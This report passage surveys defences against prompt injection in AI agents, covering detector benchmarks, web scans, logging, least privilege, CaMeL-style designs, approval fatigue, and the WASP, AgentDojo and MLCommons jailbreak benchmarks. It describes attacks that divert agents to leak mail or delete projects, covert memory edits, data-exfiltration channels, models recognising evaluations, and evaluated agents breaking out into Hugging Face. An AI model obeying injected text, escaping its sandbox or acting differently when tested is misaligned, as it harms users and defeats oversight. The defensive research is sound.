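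The tests against detectors used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent does tasks with email, calendars and similar tools. The results below are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first column of figures shows how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed with the defence on.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
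| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

The first column shows the base-rate problem. Protect AI and PIGuard flagged so much harmless material that the agent completed about half as many tasks as before. PromptGuard barely reduced task completion, but it rarely stopped even the fixed attack. PIGuard resisted best, but a buyer who tested it only with the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that it was perfect.

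One objection is that the search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a stranger posting a review would never see. Nasr and colleagues answer that a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker having little knowledge or computing power. This is a standard requirement in security, and it is fair here because the three detectors other than Model Armor are not proprietary, so an attacker can practise on a private copy.

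The human contest is less open to this objection. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which defences they faced, if any. Together, they beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

The contest's success rates per submission are a rougher guide, because participants' skill and effort varied so much. Against five of the six models, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard on than with no defence. The detector is very unlikely to have made the attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects skill and effort. The same caution applies to MELON's encouraging 0.4% success rate.

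Detectors increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. When the search succeeded, it typically took 13 attempts against undefended Gemini and 46 against Gemini with PIGuard. Operators should log the extra failures, because a burst of near-identical flagged messages is a better alert than any single one.

Attackers can avoid leaving that trail by practising elsewhere. MemGhost trained its attack generator on a shadow copy of a personal assistant, and the generator then wrote each email in one go, so a target may see only the finished attack. Across 56 new test cases, the full attack succeeded in 87.5% of runs against the open-source agent OpenClaw when the agent was working in the background. The test didn't measure detectors, and the emails started in the inbox, so no spam filter could stop them.

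Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited part of a defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Google's security team doesn't expect a final fix. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect injection is not a problem that "you 'solve' and move on".

### What real attackers were doing in 2026

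Most attacks found in public so far are unsophisticated. The best evidence comes from two scans of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot and found the more than 12,000 injections cited in the first section. The injections came from only 285 hosts, and site operators had placed 81% of them on their own sites. Only 220 were in comments and other user posts, where the shop's attacker would plant one.

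The researchers found about 3,300 more injections through two search engines for internet-connected servers. Many in the combined set weren't attacks on users. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI bots and 1,500 to manipulate reputations.

Google's scan, published in April 2026, found pranks, self-promotion, attempts to deter AI crawlers, and requests for AI summarisers to add context. A small number of injections were designed to steal data or delete files. Most looked like experiments or jokes by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. The 32% rise in malicious injections mentioned in the first section comes from this scan, but Google gave no counts, so the rise may be from a very small base.

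Both scans searched for known phrases, so neither could find attacks that avoided them. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, but this is weak evidence for phrase filters because the search was for familiar wording. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private email, calendars and company documents, where a targeted attack on an assistant would be. The scans counted planted text and did not measure how many victims it had.

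Other reports from 2026 point to growing interest in prompt injection but few confirmed incidents. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. The same month, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reported that OWASP had kept prompt injection at the top of its list of risks.

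Most of the alarming cases are demonstrations by researchers rather than attacks by criminals. They include the Gemini calendar attack, the Manus email, Ghostjacking and MemGhost. The security company Thales also got instructions into OpenClaw through message metadata that users barely see. OpenClaw's developers added countermeasures in version 2026.4.23, according to Euro Security's *Prompt injections remain the Achilles’ heel of autonomous AI agents*. Demonstrations show that an attack worked on a particular version, but not how often anyone uses it.

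The two kinds of evidence are reasonably consistent. Mass-produced injection text on the web got at most 8% compliance in tests, while MemGhost's emails, tuned to one kind of assistant, succeeded most of the time. An operator whose assistant only summarises public pages mainly faces mass-produced attacks today. An assistant with access to a company's email is worth a tailored attack, and the lack of reported incidents is weak reassurance, partly because victims may not notice them.

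### What to log

When a customer complains that a stranger has her address, the shop has to work out which review caused it, what the assistant did and who else was affected. The chat won't show this. In the MemGhost tests, for instance, the assistant's edits to its own memory never appeared in the conversation. Nor can the shop count on running the conversation again, because a model may respond differently the second time. The log has to record what happened:

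- The user's request, the version of the system prompt, and the exact model.
- Every outside document the model read, with its source, author and time of arrival, both as it arrived and in the form the model received.
- Every tool call the model proposed, with its full details, whether or not the application carried it out, and the result.
- Any human approval, including what the screen showed the person who approved it.
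- Every change to the agent's memory or stored files, with the text before and after, and the document that the agent had just read.
- Every detector score, with the detector's version and the time, so that investigators can tell whether a warning came before or after the action.
- The final answer to the user.

One session number should link all of these, and the agent should appear under its own name, separate from the user's. With such a log, an investigator can fill in most fields of the threat model for a real incident. The shop can also search for other sessions where the assistant read the same review.

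A log this complete is sensitive because it holds private messages as well as attacks. The shop should restrict who can read it and delete old entries. The attacker's text in the log is still untrusted, so the shop should keep Ghostjacking in mind before giving the log to an AI agent to analyse.

### Storing and passing on a sample

Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* explains that a payload stored in a database does nothing unless an agent reads it. Safe storage therefore means keeping the sample away from agents. Unlike a malware file, which somebody has to run, the sample can take effect when an agent reads it. Ordinary office tools are now a risk, because an assistant that summarises email, searches shared folders or triages support tickets may read a sample that an employee has pasted there.

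Investigators should store the sample of the suspected injection in an encrypted file, in a location that no assistant or search index can open. They should keep the original file unchanged, because copying and pasting can strip invisible characters or formatting that made the attack work. A screenshot isn't a safe substitute, since many models can read text in images.

The incident ticket can then hold a plain description, the threat-model fields and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Colleagues can use the hash to look for exact copies without seeing the payload, but they will miss any copy in which even one character has changed. Anyone who needs the text can ask for it. The investigator should send the password through a separate channel and record who received the file.

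An edited copy is enough for most recipients. The investigator can remove customers' details and replace the attacker's address with one that leads nowhere, so that a mistake doesn't send real data to the attacker. Someone who has to replay the original should do so on an isolated copy of the system, with invented customers and no outside connections.

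## Limiting what an injected instruction can do

Researchers can safely replay an attack in an isolated copy of a system because the injected instructions can't affect anything outside it. Designers can build some of the same isolation into a live system. If a mail assistant has no tool for deleting messages, no wording can make it delete one. To plan this defence, designers need a list of what the system can do, but they don't need to know what wording an attacker might try.

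The NCSC's design advice starts from the same point. David C tells designers to assume that an attacker who confuses the model can use every tool it can call, and to ask what the worst result would be. He wants them to rely more on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies a fixed rule, than on attempts to keep hostile text away from the model. He also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company can't search its files, so a model reading that email shouldn't be able to either. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

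### Why a low success rate is not a boundary

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in outside text, and the newest models are much better at it. Suppose that a company's assistant reads a user's mail, summarises it and sends replies, and that a malicious email takes control of it only 2% of the time. An attacker sends 100 of them. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability 0.98^100, so the chance of at least one success is

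1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

For a success rate *p* and *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This assumes that every attempt has the same odds regardless of earlier results, which isn't true of real attempts. The 2% is an average over many emails, and it could mean that two in every hundred always work and the rest never do. In that case, resending an email that failed would never succeed, even after a hundred tries, and an attacker who had one of the two that work would need only one try.

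Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has measured the effect of repeated attempts. The figures below come from coverage of its results in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and TechFeed. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
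|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Repeating an attack raised its success rate less than the formula predicts in all four tests. An attacker who revises the text after each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts, as the adaptive searches by Nasr and colleagues did. An attacker can also target many inboxes instead of one. At a success rate of 0.2%, sending one email to each of 10,000 assistants would hijack about 20 of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

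The Opus 5 figures date from July 2026 and come from its system card, the testing report a developer publishes with a new model. According to TechFeed, Anthropic built the newer benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models already had near-perfect scores. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in a separate test of browser agents.

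These rates depend heavily on the setting. Attackers working through the screen eventually beat Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases, and still did in 57.1% with added safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. OpenAI found a similar difference in GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Few direct attacks through chat worked, but more succeeded through tools and outside content.

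Buyers can't easily compare developers because each publishes different information. According to a VentureBeat comparison from spring 2026, Anthropic reported results for four settings and for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, and Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one direct comparison, a test Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode, where a classifier checks each action. Without those checks, the average success rate was 0.09%, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with its own automatic reviewer and 19.03%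 without it, though OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

The attacks were tuned against an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to the models under test. Even with adapted attacks, zero successes in 720 tries wouldn't establish that the true rate is zero, because a rate of 0.4% would produce the same result about one time in eighteen.

A low attack success rate is useful, but it is measured on one model, in one setting, against one set of attacks. A rule in code that blocks email to unknown recipients applies in the same way on every attempt, regardless of who wrote the instruction.

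### Taking away permissions

Least privilege is the old security principle of giving a program only the access its task requires. The company with the mail assistant could apply it by having the application check each recipient against the user's contacts before sending a message and refuse any address that isn't among them.

An email that asks the assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger's address now fails, however many times it is sent. The 87% figure still applies if the hundred emails ask for a misleading summary instead. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar assistant and lists several of the harms below.

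| What the assistant might do | With the rule | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Send private mail to a stranger's address | Gone | Nothing more needed |
| Send private mail to an attacker who is already a contact, or who controls a contact's account | Remains | Rules on which data each contact may receive |
| Ask a colleague, in the user's name, to approve something or ignore an alert | Remains | The user's approval of each message |
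| Delete or hide an urgent email | Remains | Removing the tools for deleting and moving mail |
| Leak data through a link or an image that loads from outside | Remains | Blocking outside links and images in whatever the assistant writes |
| Give the user a false summary | Remains | Showing the original beside the summary |

Changing the assistant's permissions cannot remove the last harm, because its job is to write summaries. If an injected instruction leads it to put the wrong bank account number in a summary, the user may make the payment themselves, even if the assistant has no payment tool.

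A drawback of the rule is that the assistant can no longer reply to a new customer itself. It can draft a reply for the user to send, but a hidden instruction in the customer's email could make it put private data in the draft, perhaps in characters that don't show on the screen.

Permission to use a tool is often too broad. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent is allowed to pay this vendor, and the amount is under its limit, so every check on the payment tool passes. But renewing the subscription is outside the agent's task, because it commits the company to a contract. OpenAI recommends tying authority to the task, with credentials that expire soon afterwards, and requiring a separate decision for any new commitment. The guide also warns that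 an update may let a read-only connector write data, so new functions should stay off until someone has reviewed them.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a very strict version called the action selector. The model turns a customer's request into one choice from a fixed menu, such as a link to the last order or the page for changing a password. It never sees what the action returns, so text planted in an order or a review can't affect it. This would suit a simple help desk, but the shop's assistant could no longer tell a customer whether a coat runs small.

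Looser rules can still help considerably. Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, reduced the success rate of indirect injections from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, according to a note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

### Keeping three capabilities apart

Permissions that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let a stranger steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (which carries the instruction), and a way to communicate with the outside (which carries the data away). An ordinary mail assistant has all three by default. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

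Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule and extends it beyond theft. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

The list includes changing something because an attacker can do damage, such as deleting files, without receiving any data. If a task needs all three, the agent has to start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, which usually means getting a person's approval.

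Meta considers three restrictions on an imaginary "Email-Bot". It could read mail only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't help with mail from anyone new, and a trusted sender may still forward a stranger's text. It could work without real data, but that is only practical in a test environment, since managing an inbox requires real mail. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The last option is the most practical, but it leaves most of the harms in the table above in place. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover lesser harms such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

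An agent can also change configuration while it is running. In Meta's example, the agent starts with open access to the internet and no private data, then makes a one-way switch in which it loses the ability to communicate externally before it gains access to internal systems.

Developers usually cut the outside channel, since this reduces usefulness the least. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. OpenAI says injected text can still affect an answer's accuracy. Willison welcomed the setting because its rules are deterministic and don't depend on an AI system's judgment, but he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against determined data theft. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at elevated risk, who may accept losing some features.

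It is hard to find every outside channel. Willison collected several cases in 2026 where a developer had a sensible rule and researchers found a way round it:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only listed sites, but the list included a service on which an attacker could also hold an account.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and opening such a message could load an image from an attacker's server.
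- Claude's tool for fetching web pages refused addresses that the model had made up, but it would follow links on pages it had already fetched, so the choice of links could itself carry information. Anthropic has closed this gap.

A designer has to list every way in which data could leave, including messages that seem to stay with the user.

### Fixing the plan before reading

An assistant can keep all its tools without letting injected instructions choose which ones it calls. In the plan-then-execute design, the model reads only the user's request before listing the tool calls it needs. The application then runs those calls and refuses any others. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the user asks the assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", and the plan is to read today's calendar and email John at a fixed address. If a stranger's calendar invite contains an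 instruction to write to someone else, the model reads it only after the plan is set, so the application refuses to send that email.

The invite can still change what the email to John contains, because the plan fixes which actions happen but not everything that goes into them. The more flexible the tools, the more an injected instruction can change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant whose plan includes only commands for finding and moving files. Planted text could still cause it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

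*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a precise test for what such an agent may reveal. A useful agent always discloses something. For example, a reply to a meeting request tells the sender whether the user is free. The paper therefore compares the real agent with a reference agent that discloses only what the plan discloses anyway. The real agent passes if, whenever an attacker can use an injection to distinguish two possible values of the user's data, the attacker could also distinguish them by observing the reference agent. The agent may therefore reveal whether the user is free at three, because the reply reveals that anyway, but it fails if an injection makes the reply vary with the user's salary.

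Planning without access to untrusted text works less well when that text contains the details of the request. *PlanGuard* (2026), which describes a defence built around an isolated planner, gives "Pay the bill in the email" as an example. The planner can confirm that a payment belongs in the plan, but it can't check the amount or the payee because it has no access to the email. An agent that answers questions from a database can no longer use the first result to decide whether it needs another query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect mail assistants to lose little, since strangers' mail should rarely determine which actions an assistant takes.

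### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

In 2023, Willison proposed a stricter design that uses two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, sits between them.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to forward an invoice to the address given in a supplier's email. The privileged model calls the quarantined model to find the address. The orchestrator stores the result under a label, such as VAR1, and passes only the label to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests that the invoice be sent to VAR1, and the orchestrator inserts the real address when it makes the call. If the supplier's email also contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the only model that reads it cannot delete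 anything.

Sometimes the privileged model needs to know something about the text to continue. The orchestrator can pass on an answer in a form too narrow to hold an instruction, such as yes or no, a number, or one category from a fixed list. To collect a month's invoices, for example, the system can run a separate quarantined model on each file and ask only whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can still be included wrongly, but it can't affect the decision on any other file.

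Separating the models protects the choice of action much better than the content, because the quarantined model is still as vulnerable to injection as before. It might return the attacker's address in place of the supplier's, and the privileged model could not detect the change. Any reply it drafts may contain false statements, or private data from other material it was given.

### Rules that follow the data

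Content is harder to control because the right rule depends on where each piece came from. Information-flow control attaches that history to the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how it works for agents. Every item carries two labels. One says whether the item is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the model writes something new from several items, the result is untrusted if any of them was, and its permitted readers are only the people who may read all of them:

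readers(new) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both. Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call, using two rules. The trusted-action rule permits a call if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make it. The permitted-flow rule permits a call if everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it. A call that sends data needs to satisfy only one of these rules.

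The mail assistant can therefore still send the summary to Ben after reading a stranger's email, but it can't send it to Dev or the stranger. It could also send Ben a falsified summary, because the permitted-flow rule protects secrets but doesn't ensure that the content is true.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines this tracking with the two-model design. A privileged model writes a small program from the user's request, and the system checks the origin of the data in each tool call as the program runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox, which restricts the system as a whole. A sandbox that permits email will let through a plausible email containing secrets, but a rule based on the data's origin can stop it.

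In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible, because its planning model can read untrusted text. Once it does, FIDES treats the planner's whole context as untrusted and restricts its later actions.

These guarantees hold only if the labels and rules are correct. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the user, the tools and the planning model are trustworthy, so their threat model excludes jailbreaks and malicious tool descriptions.

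Critics usually object that such systems finish fewer tasks, up to 30% fewer on AgentDojo. Kolluri and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because the unprotected agent in those tests acts freely, whereas real products without such tracking ask a person before any consequential action. They therefore counted how often agents asked for approval. The results below are for agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini, and PRUDENTIA is the team's own design.

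| Agent | Tasks completed without asking anyone | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No tracking; asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic tracking | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

The rules can be seen as making an agent more independent, because they identify the actions it can take without a person's approval. PRUDENTIA does better than FIDES partly because its planner takes the rules into account and avoids opening untrusted text unnecessarily.

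No attack succeeded against the tracked agents in AgentDojo, but that result depends on the assumption that a person would reject every harmful call sent for approval. The evidence from WASP, a benchmark of agents browsing simulated websites, is firmer. Attacks diverted the unprotected agents in 14.6–61.1% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA, which asked for no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. But WASP was an easy case, because the user's tasks were to comment on a post or upvote it, and the agent could do both without reading any untrusted text.

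### Asking a person

Every design so far passes its hardest cases to a human, and people are poor at judging them. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers, gave them a coding task, and at one point replaced the command in a permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

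The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic replacement. The decline within sessions is harder to attribute to either factor, and it is consistent with behaviour outside the experiment, where users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's replacement is auto mode, whose classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people caught only 6 that it missed. It is a much better reviewer than a tired human, but Willison points to the 11% it failed to block. He accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He doubts that any version could catch a software package whose routine-looking setup instructions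 fetch a second, malicious package. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Asking for approval less often should make each request matter more. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list of ten items. The agent can ask for approval ten times, or ask once whether the user trusts the email and then do all ten. Asking once saves effort, but a user who endorses an email with a hidden eleventh item has given that item authority too. The request should therefore show the text exactly as the model will receive it.

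People do read some requests before answering. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although many of the plan rejections are probably about quality rather than safety.

### Whether the agent is still worth having

People want to tell an agent "deal with my inbox" and leave the rest to it. The agent then has to choose its actions based on what the emails contain, which these designs restrict. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents can do useful work safely.

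How much usefulness is lost to these limits depends on the task. The WASP agents lost none, but an assistant that can't take a payee from an email would be of little use to an accounts department. Too many limits can also make security worse. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work push people towards less governed tools. When an employee pastes company mail into a personal chatbot, none of the company's limits apply.

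The mail assistant can sort, label and draft freely. Fixed rules should cover actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending mail outside the company, deleting it and paying bills, and a person should decide the few cases that the rules can't. A user who asks it to "deal with my inbox" would come back to a sorted inbox, a folder of drafts and perhaps three questions.

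## Testing a system and reporting results without releasing the prompts

A company that has restricted its mail assistant still has to find out whether the restrictions work, and the direct way is to have a red team attack the assistant. The team can do this without harming anyone, and it can publish its findings without the prompts. But readers then have to trust a result they can't reproduce.

### Setting up a harmless test

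The team needs written permission from the system's owner before testing starts. The permission should name the testers, the system, the dates, the attacks allowed and a person who can stop the test. If the system runs on another company's model, the team should also check that company's terms, which may prohibit adversarial testing.

The team attacks an isolated copy of the system filled with invented data. The copy should have the same model, system prompt, tools and permissions as the original, because changing any of these could change the result. It should hold no working passwords for real services. Distinctive data works best. If a made-up customer's address appears nowhere else, any message containing it must have drawn on the test records.

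Testers should check that the test environment is isolated by trying to get out of it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that it hosted internally, and said it was adding stronger protections around future evaluations.

The safest thing for the planted text to request is a marker word, an unusual word that the agent has no other reason to write. If the shop's assistant answers a question about a coat and includes the word from a planted review, the review's author has controlled part of the answer. The prompt still isn't safe to publish, because an attacker can keep the wording and replace the harmless goal.

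In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) object that getting an agent to print a harmless string doesn't show that an attacker could do real damage. An agent might repeat a stranger's word but refuse to send the stranger an address. The team can get closer to the real attack by asking the agent to send the invented address to a mailbox inside the copy, since this uses the same permissions as a theft.

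An artificial goal may also reveal to the model that it is being tested. *WARP*, a study of browser agents, covered six models and four benchmarks. When asked what each run was for, the models classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as evaluations. Adding an explicit hint that the run was an evaluation cut the attack success rate on one benchmark by 10.9 points, while an unrelated hint of the same length did not. Testers should therefore choose marker words, names and data that look ordinary.

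Jailbreak tests are harder to make harmless. Developers train safeguards to block harmful requests, so a tester learns little by making an innocent one. A successful test therefore produces harmful text. The team can only limit who sees that text, by storing the responses securely and reporting totals.

### Diverting an agent and completing an attack

WASP runs web agents on private copies of two sites, one for software projects and one for discussion. The attacker can post issues and comments like any user, but can't change the layout or edit other people's posts. WASP combines 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project, with two easy user tasks and two ways of planting the injected text, for a total of 84 cases.

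Evtimov and colleagues score each case twice. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the agent abandoned the user's task. A fixed rule checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for example whether a project was deleted. Depending on the model and setup, attacks diverted the agents in 16–86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0–17%. In the worst setup, OpenAI's o1 was diverted in 72 of the 84 cases and completed the attacker's task in 14.

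Many of the diverted agents failed to complete the attack because they clicked on the wrong things or returned to the user's task. The researchers call this "security through incompetence". The completion rate is therefore the better guide to damage from the current agent. If a company replaced that agent with a more capable one, more attacks could succeed with no change in its defences, a risk that the diversion rate helps to show.

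Readers miss this distinction when they see only one number. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP's 16–86% as "attack success rates", which suggests that attackers achieved their goals up to 86% of the time.

AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that appeared in earlier sections, measures completed attacks. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four settings filled with dummy data: an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and paired every task with every goal in the same setting. The office has 40 tasks and 6 goals, for instance, so it supplies 240 of the benchmark's 629 cases. Its three measures are:

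- *Benign utility*, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- *Utility under attack*, the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- *Targeted attack success rate*, the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The two utility measures are necessary because an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure. In one WASP setup, GPT-4o-mini never completed an attacker's goal, but it completed only 30% of its users' tasks.

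AgentDojo scores all three measures with ordinary code that inspects the inbox, bank account or other records after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as judge because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge. WASP accepts this risk by using a model to score diversion, because code can't easily detect that an agent has only begun to depart from the user's task.

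AgentDojo also checks whether the agent can carry out each attacker goal when it's presented as an ordinary user request, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). If the agent can't, a failed attack is no evidence that the agent resisted it.

*StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes outside instructions that help the user. A defence that ignores every instruction in outside text should therefore do badly on it.

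### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

The papers on WASP and AgentDojo print attack wording, so anyone can rerun those attacks. MLCommons published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* without the attack prompts.

MLCommons tested three smaller and five larger open-weight models, which anyone can download. It ranked the candidates by recent downloads and took at most one model per company in each size class. It chose open-weight models partly because it could control who kept copies of its prompts, whereas a company that hosts its own model might retain them. The leading commercial models are therefore missing from the results.

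The test starts from 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards. MLCommons chose them from a public practice set of about 12,000. It ran the full set on 12 models, kept the prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two, and favoured those that most models had answered safely. Two reviewers then picked the final 24 for each hazard, preferring short, direct requests that would be easy to disguise. The seeds are useful for measuring the effect of an attack, but they aren't a random sample of harmful requests.

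MLCommons implemented twelve attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, covering all eight categories of its taxonomy. It reports results for eleven, because its automated judge couldn't handle the one that used deceptive framing. It sent each model every seed prompt as written, then disguised versions of the same prompt under the same settings. The harmful request is the same in both, so a difference in results should come from the disguise, provided the judge is equally accurate on both.

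The judge, which combines several language models, scores each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and again on whether it gives practical help. For nine hazards, a 2 on either scale marks the response as unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only the practical help score counts.

MLCommons summarises the results as a Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate without attack − safe-response rate under attack.

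Without an attack, 11.08% of responses were unsafe. Under attack, 18.65% were unsafe, an increase of 7.57 percentage points.

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure in version 0.5 of the benchmark, where text models had an average gap of 19.8 points. The fall to 7.57 doesn't show that models became safer, because MLCommons changed the models, seeds, attacks and judge. Within the new average, the three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero.

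Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The models may have recognised the disguise and refused because of it, they may have failed to understand the disguised request, or the judge may have failed to decode harmful responses. MLCommons can't yet tell which explanation is right. A useful next test would put harmless requests in the same disguises. If a model refuses them, it is reacting to the disguise itself, and if it can't answer them, it probably hasn't understood the disguise.

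The results also differ by hazard, as this selection shows.

| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

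The gaps were largest for violent crime and weapons, where the models were best at refusing plain requests. MLCommons explains that the attacks get round refusals, so they have the most effect where models refuse most. However, the baselines are small. Each hazard has 192 responses without attack (24 seeds across eight models), so 1.56% is three responses.

Developers can learn from the results for each attack category without seeing any prompts. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that put the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct overrides and altered wording had rates of 12.0–14.9%, not far above the rate with no attack. A developer with limited time should probably address role-play attacks before those that use unusual characters.

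### Errors in the scoring

MLCommons checked its judge against 859 responses that people had labelled. The judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. MLCommons had tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, accepting more false alarms. MLCommons reports that the judge in version 0.5 had a miss rate of 17.1% and a false-alarm rate of 29.7%, though the two versions may not have been tested on equally difficult responses.

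The human labels are also uncertain. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses and agreed well on whether each was unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88. Only one person labelled each of the remaining responses.

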